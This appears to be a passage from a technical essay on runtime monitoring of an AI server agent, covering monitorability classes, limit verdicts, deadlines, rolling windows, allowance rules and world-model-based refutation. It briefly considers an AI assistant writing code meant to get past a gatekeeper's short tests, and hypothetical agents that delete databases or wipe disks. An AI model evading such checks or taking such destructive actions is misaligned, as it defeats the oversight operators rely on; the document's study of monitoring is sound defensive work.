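Software can test whether a requirement written in LTL is BLS-monitorable, but Bauer proved that the problem is PSpace-complete. The test needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but the problem is as hard as any that can be solved within that limit, so researchers generally believe it has no fast solution. Testing whether a formula expresses a safety requirement is just as hard, so a company that cares about missed violations gains nothing by settling for the weaker test of BLS-monitorability.

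### From safety to averages

We can sort requirements more finely by how often a log has to pass a test. The test can be anything checkable on a finite log, such as "the total so far is at most 50" or "the service is up at the last step". Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy, often called the safety-progress hierarchy, sorts requirements this way. The last row of the table goes beyond that hierarchy.

| Class | A run meets the requirement if … | Pattern |
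|---|---|---|
| Safety | every prefix passes the test | for all $n$ |
| Guarantee | at least one prefix passes | for some $n$ |
| Obligation | it meets a finite "and/or" combination of safety and guarantee requirements | |
| Response | infinitely many prefixes pass | for all $N$, some $n \ge N$ |
| Persistence | all prefixes from some point on pass | for some $N$, all $n \ge N$ |
| Third level | for each $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, all prefixes from some point on pass the $k$-th test | for all $k$, some $N$, all $n \ge N$ |

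Safety and guarantee form the first level, and response and persistence form the second. Every safety or guarantee requirement is also an obligation, and every obligation is both a response and a persistence requirement. It therefore makes sense to place each requirement in the smallest class that contains it.

Small changes in wording can move a limit on an average into a different class. Suppose the upper average must be at most $r$. This means that for every margin $1/k$, the running average eventually stays at or below $r + 1/k$. There are infinitely many margins, each with its own starting point, so the requirement is on the third level.

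If the upper average has to be strictly below $r$, the running average must eventually stay at or below $r - 1/k$ for some fixed $k$. A test can go through all pairs of a margin $1/k$ and a starting point, keeping each pair until the log shows a running average above $r - 1/k$ at or after that starting point. The run meets the requirement exactly if the test eventually stops changing its pair, so this is a persistence requirement.

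The condition that the lower average is at most $r$ is a response requirement, because the running average only has to keep returning to $r$ or arbitrarily close to it.

Manna and Pnueli's top class consists of finite combinations of response and persistence requirements, and it includes every requirement that LTL can express. The requirement that the upper average be at most $r$ is not in this class, so it is more complex than any requirement LTL can express.

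The next table classifies the requirements discussed so far. Here $r$ is a rate strictly between 0 and 1, and "full repair" means the version with a logged check.

| Requirement | Smallest class | Can every log still lead to a verdict? | Which runs never get a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 incidents in the first 1,000 steps | Safety and guarantee | Yes | None |
| At most 50 incidents in total | Safety | Yes | All that meet it |
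| At most 3 incidents in any 1,000 consecutive steps | Safety | Yes | All that meet it |
| No outage longer than 60 steps | Safety | Yes | All that meet it |
| A full backup at some point | Guarantee | Yes | All that break it |
| One recovery | Guarantee | Yes | All that break it |
| No backup ever deleted, and a full backup at some point | Obligation | Yes | All in which the agent deletes no backup |
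| Recovery requirement | Response | No | All |
| First step is a backup, plus the recovery requirement | Response | No | All that start with a backup |
| Lower average at most $r$ | Response | No | All |
| Lasting recovery, or full repair | Persistence | No | All |
| Total harm finite | Persistence | No | All |
| Some common bound on all outages | Persistence | No | All |
| Upper average strictly below $r$ | Persistence | No | All |
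| Infinite total cost strictly below 1, with arbitrarily small costs | Persistence | Yes | All whose running total stays below 1 |
| Upper average at most $r$ | Third level | No | All |
| Running average settles at a limit of at most $r$ | Third level | No | All |
| Window limit, plus upper average at most 1 per 1,000 | Third level | Yes | All that keep the window limit |

All obligations are BLS-monitorable. Bauer reports that Falcone and colleagues at first also concluded that all BLS-monitorable requirements are obligations, but later corrected this. The strict limit on the infinite total and the combined rule are both counterexamples. Both are BLS-monitorable because, after any log, enough further costs or incidents would refute them. But each also contains a part that no log can settle, so neither is an obligation.

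### Verdicts that may change

Everything so far assumes that a verdict is final. If a monitor may revise its verdicts, it can give one for any requirement. The logic RV-LTL keeps the permanent verdicts and splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false" by evaluating the formula as if the log were the complete run.

A provisional answer adds nothing for a safety requirement, because it is always "presumably true" until the requirement is refuted. For a guarantee requirement, it is always "presumably false" until the requirement is confirmed. Both provisional answers can occur only for requirements further down the first table. Henzinger and Saraç (2021) note in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* that, with four verdicts of this kind, one published definition counts every requirement on endless runs as monitorable. Under that definition, "monitorable" no longer distinguishes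 the cap from the recovery requirement.

Amjad and colleagues repeat an objection by O'Connor and Wickström. The example is a light that alternates between on and off at every step, with the requirement that it be on infinitely often. Most people would say the log looks fine. But RV-LTL gives "presumably true" if the log ends with the light on and "presumably false" if it ends one step later.

The objection is right about any single answer, but the whole endless sequence of answers carries information. If the light eventually stays off forever, the answers settle on "presumably false". If it keeps coming on, "presumably true" keeps coming back. The philosopher Kevin Kelly developed a theory of this kind of success in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996).

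### Deciding in the limit

Kelly's subject is scientific method. An inquirer reads an endless stream of data and after each item guesses whether a hypothesis is true. Like a requirement, the hypothesis is a set of streams. The inquirer may change the guess any number of times, and Kelly asks what the guesses do in the long run. In terms of monitors:

- A monitor *verifies in the limit* if its guesses settle on "yes" exactly when the run meets the requirement.
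- It *refutes in the limit* if its guesses settle on "no" exactly when the run breaks the requirement.
- It *decides in the limit* if its guesses settle on the correct answer for every run.

Kelly shows that some monitor can verify a requirement in the limit if and only if it is a persistence requirement, and some monitor can refute it in the limit if and only if it is a response requirement. A monitor can therefore decide a requirement in the limit only if it belongs to both classes.

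A monitor can therefore refute the recovery requirement in the limit. The simplest method is to guess "yes" while the service is up and "no" while it is down, the same method that looked arbitrary for the flashing light. But no monitor can verify the requirement in the limit. Suppose an opponent controls the service and can read the monitor's guesses. The opponent takes the service down and waits for a "no", which must come because otherwise the monitor would wrongly settle on "yes" during an endless outage. The opponent then brings the service up for one step, takes it down again and waits for the next "no", repeating this forever. Every outage in this run ends, so the guesses should settle on "yes", but the monitor guesses "no" infinitely often.

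Even this kind of monitor cannot verify the requirement that the upper average be at most 1 incident per 1,000 steps. Suppose a monitor could verify it in the limit. The opponent causes 2 incidents per 1,000 steps until the running average is close to 2 and the monitor guesses "no". The opponent then lowers the rate to 1.5 until the average is close to 1.5 and the monitor guesses "no" again, and continues with 1.33, 1.25 and so on towards 1. The monitor must guess "no" at every stage, because a run that stayed at that stage's rate would violate the requirement. The upper average of the whole run is exactly 1 per 1,000, which is allowed, yet the monitor has guessed "no" infinitely often.

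No monitor can refute the limit either. The opponent causes no incidents until the monitor guesses "yes", then causes enough to raise the running average to 2 per 1,000, and repeats this forever. The run breaks the limit, but the guesses never settle on "no".

Kelly also considers a weaker standard, *gradual* verification, which the third level does allow. Instead of yes or no, the monitor outputs a score that approaches 1 exactly if the run meets the requirement. For an upper average of at most $r$, one such score is

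$$1 - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{C_n}{n} - r\right).$$

With $r = 1/1{,}000$, an agent that always causes 2 incidents per 1,000 steps gets a score that approaches 0.999. We could stretch the scale to widen the gap between this score and 1, but agents that exceed the limit by less would still score close to 1. And a score that is below 1 so far could still converge to 1.

At this point the company might as well read the running average itself. Henzinger and Saraç take a similar approach, with monitors that estimate a number and may correct the estimate after every step. For a server's longest response time, such a monitor needs two counters, and its estimate never falls. For the average response time, it needs three counters and division. The full sequence of estimates determines the true average, but any single estimate may be too high or too low by any amount.

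### A score that converges

Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, built a monitor for requirements that something happen infinitely often. Its score converges to 1 if the requirement holds and to 0 if it does not. They needed it for controllers that have to keep reaching certain goals as long as their surroundings keep doing certain things. In one example, a cleaning robot should visit every room infinitely often if every door opens infinitely often, and it has to work out which doors keep opening.

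For the server, the monitor keeps a score $w$, which starts at 1, and a decay rate $\alpha$, which starts at some $\alpha_0$ between 0 and 1. A fixed factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how $\alpha$ shrinks.

1. If the service is up, set $w$ to 1 and multiply $\alpha$ by $\lambda$.
2. If the service is down, multiply $w$ by $1-\alpha$.

If the service is never up again after its $k$-th up step, $\alpha$ stays at $\lambda^k\alpha_0$ and the score shrinks by the same factor at every step, so it goes to 0. If the service keeps coming back and no outage lasts more than $g$ steps, the score after $k$ up steps never falls below

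$$(1-\lambda^k\alpha_0)^g,$$

which approaches 1 as $k$ grows. The monitor doesn't need to know $g$.

The result requires $g$ to exist, though Krishna and colleagues extend it to outages that grow more slowly than exponentially. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an opponent could otherwise wait until the score falls below 1/2, bring the service up for one step, and repeat. The service would then be up infinitely often, but the score would never converge to 1.

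The assumption makes the problem easier because it rules out exactly such runs. If every run either has a bound on the length of its outages or contains an outage that never ends, a much simpler monitor eventually gives only the right answer. It outputs "no" while the current outage is longer than every earlier one, and "yes" otherwise. When outages are bounded, their whole-number lengths can set a new record only finitely often, so the false alarms eventually stop. An endless outage eventually becomes longer than every earlier one, and the output is "no" from then on.

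### Acting before the verdict has settled

Convergence does not guarantee that the score becomes reliable soon. Take $\alpha_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, with one step per minute. If the service is up for 100 steps and then fails forever, the score takes about half a year to fall to 1/2. If it fails after 200 up steps, a little over three hours of normal service, the score takes more than 18,000 years. The cruder monitor would output "no" as soon as the outage became the longest so far, but it would also have output "no" during every earlier outage that set a record and then ended.

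Both monitors have the same guarantee, so the company can't use it to decide which one to believe this morning. We could replace the first ten million outputs of either monitor with "yes", and it would still converge. To rely on today's output, the company has to know something about how fast the monitor converges, for instance how long an outage can last. If it knew that limit, it could raise the alarm when an outage exceeded it, and would not need a converging score.

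A converging verdict can still help with decisions that the company makes repeatedly. Suppose it chooses each morning which of two agents will administer the servers that day. If it follows guesses that eventually settle on the truth, only finitely many of its choices will rest on a wrong guess, although nobody can say in advance how many. Krishna and colleagues use their scores in this way. They prepare a strategy for each possible set of doors that keep opening, and at every step the robot picks a strategy at random, with probabilities based on the scores. They prove that with probability 1 the robot ends up using the best strategy for the doors that actually keep opening. The proof assumes bounded gaps, and also that the robot's strategy doesn't affect which doors keep opening, as long as it never blocks them permanently. In their tests the method converged within a few hundred steps,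 although in theory it can take exponentially long.

But their guarantee covers only the part of the game where the robot ends up. Early on, while the scores are still unreliable, the robot may make an irreversible move that puts some goals out of reach. Krishna and colleagues explicitly allow such mistakes. The company could not accept such a mistake in deleting the old system that the agent replaced, because if the score that justified the deletion later fell to 0, there would be nothing to switch back to.

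## Finite lifetimes, deadlines and other refutable substitutes

The company will retire its server agent one day, and the log will then be complete. Someone could object that some requirements are unrefutable only because we treat runs as endless. On this view, every real requirement concerns finitely many steps, so anyone who waits for the last step can check it.

This is true if the company fixes the lifetime in advance. If the agent works for exactly $N$ steps, every requirement depends on those $N$ steps alone, and the full log either refutes or confirms it. But the company also wants to know how long it must wait for the answer.

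### What a fixed lifetime settles, and when

Over a lifetime of 1,000,000 steps, the rate limit is a cap of 1,000 incidents. After $n$ steps, the final total will be at least $C_n$ and at most $C_n + (1{,}000{,}000 - n)$. A log therefore refutes the requirement once $C_n$ exceeds 1,000, and confirms it once

$$C_n + (1{,}000{,}000 - n) \le 1{,}000.$$

Refutation and confirmation can both come very late. An agent that causes an incident at each of its first 1,000 steps has not yet broken the requirement, because the other 999,000 steps may be free of incidents. An agent that never causes an incident is confirmed to meet the requirement only at step 999,000, after 99.9% of its lifetime. If an agent steadily causes 2 incidents per 1,000 steps, twice the permitted rate, the 1,001st incident comes at step 500,500. At 1.1 per 1,000, it comes at around step 910,000.

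A fixed lifetime distorts the recovery requirement more. Over 1,000,000 steps, "the service returns after every outage" means only that the service is up at the last step, because only an outage still under way at that step can violate it. A service can therefore meet the requirement after being down for 999,999 steps, or fail it after being up for 999,999. The company presumably cares about more than the last step. Lasting recovery, the requirement that the service stay up from some point on, reduces to the same condition.

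Often the company knows there will be a last step but not which one. If the lifetime could be anything up to 10 million steps, the company can't be sure the final average will be too high until the 10,001st incident. If the lifetime has no upper limit, no number of incidents is enough. The company can also change the lifetime. After 1,001 incidents, an agent with a contract for 1 million steps has broken its requirement, but if the company had given it 2 million steps, the same log would not settle whether the agent will meet the requirement.

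### Checking a program before it runs

A time limit has a similar effect on checks that take place before a system runs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides, from the code alone, whether each one may run. The gatekeeper applies one of three rules:

- The program never performs a certain forbidden action.
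- The program publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it receives.
- The program eventually answers every request.

Without a time limit, no procedure can confirm all and only the programs that obey the first rule. The proof uses programs that try to solve a puzzle and perform the forbidden action if they succeed. Such a program is safe exactly when its puzzle has no solution, and no general method can confirm this for every puzzle that has none. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation of the first rule by running the program until the forbidden action occurs. For the other two rules, no procedure can confirm all the obedient programs, and none can confirm all the violations.

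Now let the rules apply only to the first $T$ steps. The gatekeeper can decide all three by running the program for $T$ steps, once for the first rule, twice for the second and once per request for the third (which now covers a fixed number of requests). But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right cannot be much faster than this on every program:

1. Suppose a checker always correctly decides whether a program performs the forbidden action within $T$ steps.
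2. Write a program that runs this checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker permits the program, it performs the forbidden action. Otherwise it does nothing.
3. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within $T$ steps, its answer is wrong either way. So the checker must take too long for that.

On a computer model where running one program inside another slows it down by a constant factor, the checker needs at least a fixed fraction of $T$ steps on this program, and that fraction depends on the checker. The program's length grows only like the logarithm of $T$.

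Pérez-Acle also ran the construction with eight gatekeepers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated each program for the full limit was right about every program written against it, taking $T+1$ steps. The seven faster gatekeepers, including one that simulated programs for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

A similar objection to the finite-lifetime one is that real machines have finite memory. A program that uses at most $m$ bits of memory, including the bits that store its position in the code, has at most $2^m$ possible states. If it has not performed the forbidden action within $2^m$ steps, it has repeated a state and will never perform the action. The rule without a time limit is therefore decidable for such programs, but an always-correct checker needs on the order of $2^m$ steps for some of them,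 and $2^m$ is about $10^{30}$ for only 100 bits.

These are worst cases, and random programs are much easier to test. About 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs, each with 4 to 24 instructions, broke the first rule. A test of 8 steps missed 30% of the violations among the longest programs, a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. A short test may be good enough for ordinary code, though not for code from an assistant that is trying to get past it.

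A faster check that never admits a forbidden program has to reject some safe ones. The simplest such check admits only programs that don't contain the forbidden instruction. Among small model systems, it admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and 47.3% of the safe ones with five.

A time limit also changes the rule. Some programs publish the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds. They obey the second rule, but a test that compares the two outputs after $T$ steps fails them because one output is longer than the other. In the experiments, tests of 64 to 4,096 steps wrongly failed up to 0.37% of the compliant programs, and longer tests did no better.

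### Why every substitute has a cost

The company can replace its rate and recovery requirements with others that a log can refute before the last step. Any such substitute will reject some runs that the original requirement accepts.

To see why, let $L$ be a liveness requirement, such as the rate limit, and let $S$ be a safety requirement that excludes at least one run. Then $S$ has a bad prefix $u$. Since no log refutes $L$, some continuation of $u$ meets $L$. The resulting run meets the original requirement $L$ but violates the substitute $S$.

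The company can therefore only choose which acceptable runs the substitute will reject. But it can make sure that every run that meets the substitute also meets the original requirement. Deadlines, suitable window limits and allowance rules all guarantee this.

### Deadlines

"Restored within $k$ steps" means that whenever the service is down after some step, it is up after at least one of the next $k$ steps. A run breaks this exactly when it contains $k+1$ down steps in a row. The log up to the last of these steps is a bad prefix, so the deadline is a safety requirement. The deadline also implies the recovery requirement, because it limits every outage to at most $k$ steps.

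With one step per minute and $k = 60$, an outage that never ends breaks the deadline in its 61st minute. The agent whose outages last 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on breaks it during the sixth outage, which lasts 64 minutes. The deadline also rules out an agent that has one 61-minute outage and then keeps the service up forever. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the company chose $k$. If it cannot tolerate an outage of more than an hour, the deadline fits its needs better than the original requirement. If $k$ was a guess at how long repairs usually take, the company may reject a good agent because of one slow repair. Raising $k$ to 1,440 avoids this, but an endless outage then breaks the deadline only after a day.

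Kupferman and colleagues point out that temporal logic can express a deadline without a new operator. "Up within 2 steps" means "up now, or at the next step, or at the one after", and longer deadlines nest "next" more deeply. For $k = 1{,}440$ the nesting is 1,440 levels deep, which can make the description that a model checker works with very large. This is one reason people write "eventually" instead. Another is that they may not know $k$ yet, because it depends on a system that nobody has built or that will change later.

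A monitor can handle any $k$, however large, because it only has to count the steps of the current outage. But the requirement must specify $k$, since no log can refute the claim that some bound on the outages exists. A supplier who knows that a bound exists therefore has to state its value before the company can hold the supplier to it.

The starting point of a deadline also matters. The system in the earlier example may fail for one step at any time and then works forever. No deadline counted from the start of the run fits all its runs, but a deadline of one step counted from the failure does. Kupferman and colleagues also construct a task in which a controller can always succeed eventually but cannot guarantee any time bound, because its environment determines when the disturbance comes. The company should therefore count from the beginning of each outage, not from the day of installation.

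Refuting a deadline in hours or minutes also requires the assumption that something keeps recording the time. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that "eventually" is a classic liveness requirement but "soon" behaves much like a safety requirement, because time always moves on. If the logging program crashes together with the service, the log will stop without ever showing a missed deadline, so the monitor should have its own clock.

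A deadline does not limit how often outages happen. An agent can keep the service down for 60 minutes, bring it up for one, and repeat this forever. It meets the 60-minute deadline every time, but the service is up only 1.6% of the time. To rule this out, the company has to count the minutes of downtime over a longer period.

### Rolling windows

A rolling-window limit caps the number of incidents in any stretch of a fixed length. The company's earlier combined rule allowed 3 incidents in any 1,000 consecutive steps, so it did not enforce the average. Suppose the company now allows only 1. Two incidents less than 1,000 steps apart refute this limit, and a monitor only has to store the time of the last incident.

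The limit implies the required average. Cut the first $n$ steps into blocks of 1,000, with a shorter last block if necessary. There are $\lceil n/1{,}000 \rceil$ blocks, where the brackets mean rounding up, and each contains at most 1 incident. Hence

$$C_n \le \left\lceil \frac{n}{1{,}000} \right\rceil < \frac{n}{1{,}000} + 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C_n}{n} < \frac{1}{1{,}000} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

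The last term goes to 0, so the upper average is at most 1 per 1,000. Similarly, a limit of $b$ incidents in any $\ell$ steps implies a long-run average of at most $b/\ell$.

The limit rejects any agent whose incidents ever come close together. Suppose an agent causes two incidents in a row once every 10,000 steps. Its average is 0.2 per 1,000, a fifth of what the company allows, but the first pair breaks the limit. The company could instead allow 100 incidents in any 100,000 steps, which is the same rate. This longer window allows the pairs, but it also allows 100 incidents in a row. An agent that causes an incident every 500 steps would break the longer-window limit only at step 50,500, compared with step 1,000 for the shorter window.

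Researchers who study games and planning have adopted windows for a similar reason. Gaba (2026) notes in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* that a run can meet a limit on its long-run average and still behave badly over arbitrarily long stretches. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (2013) introduced a requirement that is a little more lenient than a rolling limit. Applied to the server agent, it requires that from every step, *some* stretch of at most $\ell$ steps averages at most 1 incident per 1,000 steps. For $\ell = 1{,}000$, this is the same as allowing at most 1 incident in any 1,000 steps, because an incident needs 999 clean steps after it to bring the average down to the limit. For $\ell = 10{,}000$, the agent may cause 10 incidents in a row if the next 9,990 steps are clean.

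A log can refute this version by showing a stretch that has not averaged out after $\ell$ steps. The same paper defines three looser versions that no log can refute. One ignores a finite beginning of the run, one requires only that some $\ell$ exist, and one does both. Gaba and *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (2023) use versions that ignore a finite beginning, which is convenient for their mathematics. But a company that copied such a definition into a contract could never prove a breach from its log, because the supplier could always reply that the whole log falls within the ignored beginning.

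Even the looser versions are stricter than the average. *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* describes the version with a fixed $\ell$ as a conservative approximation, because every run that satisfies it also meets the average, but some runs meet the average without satisfying it. An agent might cause 1 incident followed by 999 clean steps, then 2 incidents followed by 1,998 clean steps, then 3 followed by 2,997, and so on. Its running average converges to 1 per 1,000. But the burst of $k$ incidents takes $1{,}000k$ steps to average out, so no fixed $\ell$ is long enough for all the bursts.

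A lower average does not guarantee a suitable $\ell$. If an agent causes 2 incidents in a row at step 100, 3 at step 1,000, 4 at step 10,000 and so on, its long-run average is 0, but no $\ell$ is suitable. For finite games, however, *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* proves that a player who can guarantee an average strictly better than the threshold can also guarantee some window length, though this may require a different strategy.

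### Allowance rules

An allowance rule tolerates some clustering and still bounds the running total after every step. Suppose the company requires

$$C_n \le 10 + 0.001\,n \qquad\text{for every } n.$$

The limit starts at 10 incidents and rises steadily by one per 1,000 steps. Eleven incidents in the first 900 steps refute the rule, because the limit at that point is 10.9. Eleven in the first 1,000 steps may be acceptable, because the limit is then exactly 11. Every violation can be detected at a definite step, so the rule is a safety requirement. Dividing by $n$ gives $C_n/n \le 0.001 + 10/n$, so the rule also implies the required average.

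A monitor can keep a balance for the allowance, starting at 10. It adds 0.001 at every step, subtracts 1 for every incident, and reports a violation when the balance falls below 0. An agent that causes an incident every 500 steps takes the balance below 0 at step 10,500. An agent with a steady rate $q$ above the permitted rate $\rho$ uses up a reserve of $R$ after about $R/(q-\rho)$ steps. At 1.1 incidents per 1,000 steps, this takes around 100,000 steps, compared with about 910,000 to exceed the cap over a lifetime of 1 million.

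The company doesn't need to know the agent's lifetime to use the rule. If it retires the agent after $N$ steps, the average will be at most $0.001 + 10/N$, which is 1.1 incidents per 1,000 steps after 100,000 steps and 1.01 after 1 million. With no reserve, the average would be within the limit on every possible retirement date, but a single incident before step 1,000 would refute the rule.

Suppose the agent causes an incident at each of its first 100 steps, perhaps because someone gave it the wrong settings, and never causes another. Its long-run average is 0, but the allowance rule rejects it at step 11. With a reserve of 100, the rule would accept this run but reject one with 300 early incidents. No single reserve accepts every run with an acceptable average, because for any reserve $R$, an agent that starts with $2R+1$ incidents in a row and then causes none breaks the rule, although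 its long-run average is 0.

### From allowance rules back to the average

If we let the reserve vary from run to run, allowance rules describe the average almost exactly. Ohlmann and Skrzypczak use this fact in their proof about games on infinite graphs. For the server agent, it says that the upper average $\overline{a}$ is strictly below $r$ exactly when the run meets some allowance rule with a rate smaller than $r$:

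$$\{\overline{a} < r\} \;=\; \bigcup_{\rho < r}\;\bigcup_{R = 0,1,2,\dots} \{\, C_n \le R + \rho n \text{ for every } n \,\}.$$

Dividing by $n$, as before, proves one direction. If $C_n \le R + \rho n$ for every $n$, then $C_n/n \le \rho + R/n$, so the upper average is at most $\rho$, which is below $r$.

For the other direction, suppose $\overline{a} < r$ and choose a rate $\rho$ strictly between the two. By the definition of the upper average, the running average stays at or below $\rho$ from some step $N$ on, so $C_n \le \rho n$ for every $n \ge N$. Before step $N$, the running total is at most $C_N$. The run therefore meets the rule with rate $\rho$ and reserve $R = C_N$.

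For example, an agent that causes 10,000 incidents in its first 10,000 steps and then one every 2,000 steps has a long-run average of 0.5 incidents per 1,000 steps. It meets the allowance rule with a rate of 0.6 incidents per 1,000 steps and a reserve of 9,994, but nobody could have named that reserve before seeing the whole run.

Each rule in the union is a safety requirement, but no log can refute the union. A log with 11 incidents in 900 steps rules out a reserve of 10 at a rate of 0.001, yet it is consistent with infinitely many larger reserves. The company makes the limit refutable by committing in advance to one reserve and one rate, just as it makes recovery refutable by committing to one $k$.

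The identity fails without the word "strictly". The agent with the growing bursts has an average of exactly 1 per 1,000. At the end of the burst of $k$ incidents, its running total is $0.999k$ above $0.001n$, so no finite reserve is enough at a rate of 0.001. At any higher rate, such as 0.0011, some reserve is enough. More generally, an upper average of *at most* $r$ means that every rate above $r$ has a reserve that works for the run, and these reserves may grow without limit as the rate approaches $r$.

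### Credit from a clean past

The simple allowance rule works poorly for long-running agents because unused allowance accumulates. After 10 million steps without an incident, an agent has an unused allowance of 10,010 incidents. It could then cause 10,000 incidents in a row without breaking the rule. If it instead began to cause an incident every 500 steps, the monitor would not raise an alarm for another 10 million steps.

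The company can prevent this by capping the balance at 10. The rule then applies from every starting step, so any stretch of $n$ consecutive steps may contain at most $10 + 0.001n$ incidents. The monitor still stores only one number. After 10 million clean steps, the agent can now cause at most 10 incidents in a row without breaking the rule, and if it starts causing one every 500 steps, the monitor detects the change after 10,000 steps.

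The table compares the substitutes on four runs of 1 million steps. It gives the step at which a log first refutes each requirement.

| Run | Average over the lifetime (cap of 1,000) | At most 1 in any 1,000 steps | Allowance of $10 + 0.001n$ | Allowance with the balance limited to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incident every 500 steps | 500,500 | 1,000 | 10,500 | 10,000 |
| 100 incidents in a row, then none | Never | 2 | 11 | 11 |
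| Two incidents in a row every 10,000 steps | Never | 10,001 | Never | Never |
| None for 500,000 steps, then one every 500 | Never | 501,000 | Never | 510,000 |

In the last row, the agent causes exactly 1,000 incidents in 1 million steps, so its lifetime average is acceptable. But it spends the second half of its lifetime at twice the permitted rate, and if the company kept it running, it would break the original long-run limit. Both the window limit and the allowance with a limited balance reveal the change within about 10,000 steps. They differ on the third row, where the agent causes only a fifth of the permitted number of incidents but breaks the window limit because the incidents come in pairs.

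## Refuting or proving a requirement with the help of a world model

Deadlines, window limits and allowance rules make a requirement refutable by making it stricter. The company can instead leave the requirement as it is and use what it knows about its servers in a world model. A world model is a formal description of which runs the agent and its surroundings can produce. It rules out some continuations of a log, so the log can refute or prove more requirements.

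### Refutation relative to a model

Let $M$ be the set of runs the model allows, and let $u$ be a log that at least one of these runs begins with.

- $u$ refutes $R$ *relative to* $M$ if no run in $M$ that begins with $u$ belongs to $R$.
- $u$ confirms $R$ *relative to* $M$ if every run in $M$ that begins with $u$ belongs to $R$.

If $M$ contains every run, these are the definitions used so far. Three pieces of knowledge about the servers show how the verdicts change.

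| What the log shows | What the model adds | Verdict relative to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the customer database | Nobody can restore it, and without it at least 1 step in every 100 causes an incident | Rate limit and cap refuted |
| The service goes down after the agent has wiped the disks it starts from | Nobody can restore the disks or start the service without them | Recovery requirement refuted |
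| After 30 incidents, the agent loses all access except read access | Reading never causes an incident, and the other access never comes back | Rate limit and cap confirmed |

The first row works like the deleted configuration file in the discussion of averages, because the lowest average the agent can still achieve, 0.01 per step, is above the limit. The deletion also refutes the cap before the 51st incident occurs. If the agent has caused only 3 incidents so far, another 48 must follow within 4,800 steps.

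A model can also supply a deadline that the requirement lacks. Suppose a watchdog program tries to restart the service for the first 60 minutes of an outage and then stops permanently, and nothing else can restart it. An outage that reaches its 61st minute then refutes the recovery requirement, even though the requirement allows any delay.

A model sometimes even lets the monitor reach a verdict about events it cannot observe. In one of Bollig's examples, a system idles for an unlimited time and then enters either a recovery mode, which always means that an error has occurred, or a success mode, after which no error can occur. The monitor observes the modes but not the errors. Once the system enters either mode, the monitor can determine whether the run contains an error.

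### The lowest average still in reach

In the first row of the table, we could read off the lowest reachable average directly. Boker and colleagues give a general method for models with finitely many states and a number on every step. They treat high numbers as good, so when the numbers measure incidents, we make them negative. The method works as follows.

1. For each state $q$, find the lowest long-run average $v(q)$ that any run starting there can have. In a finite model, some run achieves it by following a finite path into a cycle and repeating the cycle forever. The path does not affect the average, so $v(q)$ is the lowest average of any cycle that the system can reach from $q$.
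2. Replace the cost of every step by the value $v$ of the state to which the step leads.
3. Give each run the highest of these new numbers.

The third step gives the refutable part of the average, which Boker and colleagues call its *safety closure*. Along a run, $v$ can rise but never fall, because any cycle the system can reach later was also reachable earlier. A log refutes "the long-run average is at most $r$" exactly when $v(q) > r$ for the current state $q$. The same test works for the upper and lower averages, since the two are equal on a run that repeats a cycle.

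Suppose a model of the company's servers has five modes, each made up of many states. The numbers are incidents per 1,000 steps, and the limit is 1.

| Mode | Rate while in this mode | Can lead to | Lowest average still possible | Highest average still possible | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 5 | All other modes | 0 | 50 | Undecided |
| Overloaded | 20 to 50 | Normal | 0 | 50 | Undecided |
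| Old hardware | 0.5 to 5 | Database lost | 0.5 | 50 | Undecided |
| Database lost | 10 to 50 | None | 10 | 50 | Refuted |
| Read-only | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | Confirmed |

The overloaded mode has a worse rate than the mode without a database, at least at the low end, but it refutes nothing because the system can still return to normal. The old hardware would refute a stricter limit of 0.4 but not the limit of 1.

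Even with the model, some violations never show in a finite log. An agent that stays in normal mode and causes 5 incidents per 1,000 steps forever breaks the limit, but its lowest reachable average remains 0. Every violation shows in some finite log only if, from each cycle whose average is above the limit, all reachable averages are also above it. Normal mode does not meet this condition, because an average of 0 is still reachable from it.

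If the log always determines the current state, the method and this test both run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The problem gets harder if the same log can leave the system in several states, but Boker and colleagues prove that constructing the refutable part still takes only polynomial time. During operation, the monitor can keep a list of the states that fit the log and use the lowest $v$ among them.

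Deciding in advance whether an average has any unrefutable part is much harder in that case. The problem is PSpace-hard, like testing an LTL formula for BLS-monitorability, and Boker and colleagues' algorithm may need exponential memory. No algorithm can decide in general whether two automata of this kind assign the same averages, so theirs cannot rely on a general equality test to compare the original automaton with its refutable part. It works because the numbers in the refutable part eventually stop changing along every run.

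*Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) describes a tool that splits quantitative automata into a refutable and an unrefutable part. The tool also includes a monitor that tracks the highest and lowest values still possible. The company's main obstacle is likely to be the model, since real servers have far too many states to list. The model's five modes are a drastic simplification, and a verdict based on them can be trusted only as far as the claim that nothing leads out of "database lost".

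### When the run leaves the model

An employee may find a forgotten copy of the database on an old laptop. Once the database is restored from that copy, the log is no longer the start of any run that the model allows, and the company can no longer rely on the verdict that the agent has broken its rate limit.

In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) use a separate verdict, "out of model", for this situation. Their monitors can also return "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". Cimatti and colleagues prove that a "satisfied" or "violated" verdict can change only to "out of model", and only if the observations stop fitting the assumptions. Stronger assumptions can turn "unknown" into a definite verdict, but the system can then depart from the model in more ways.

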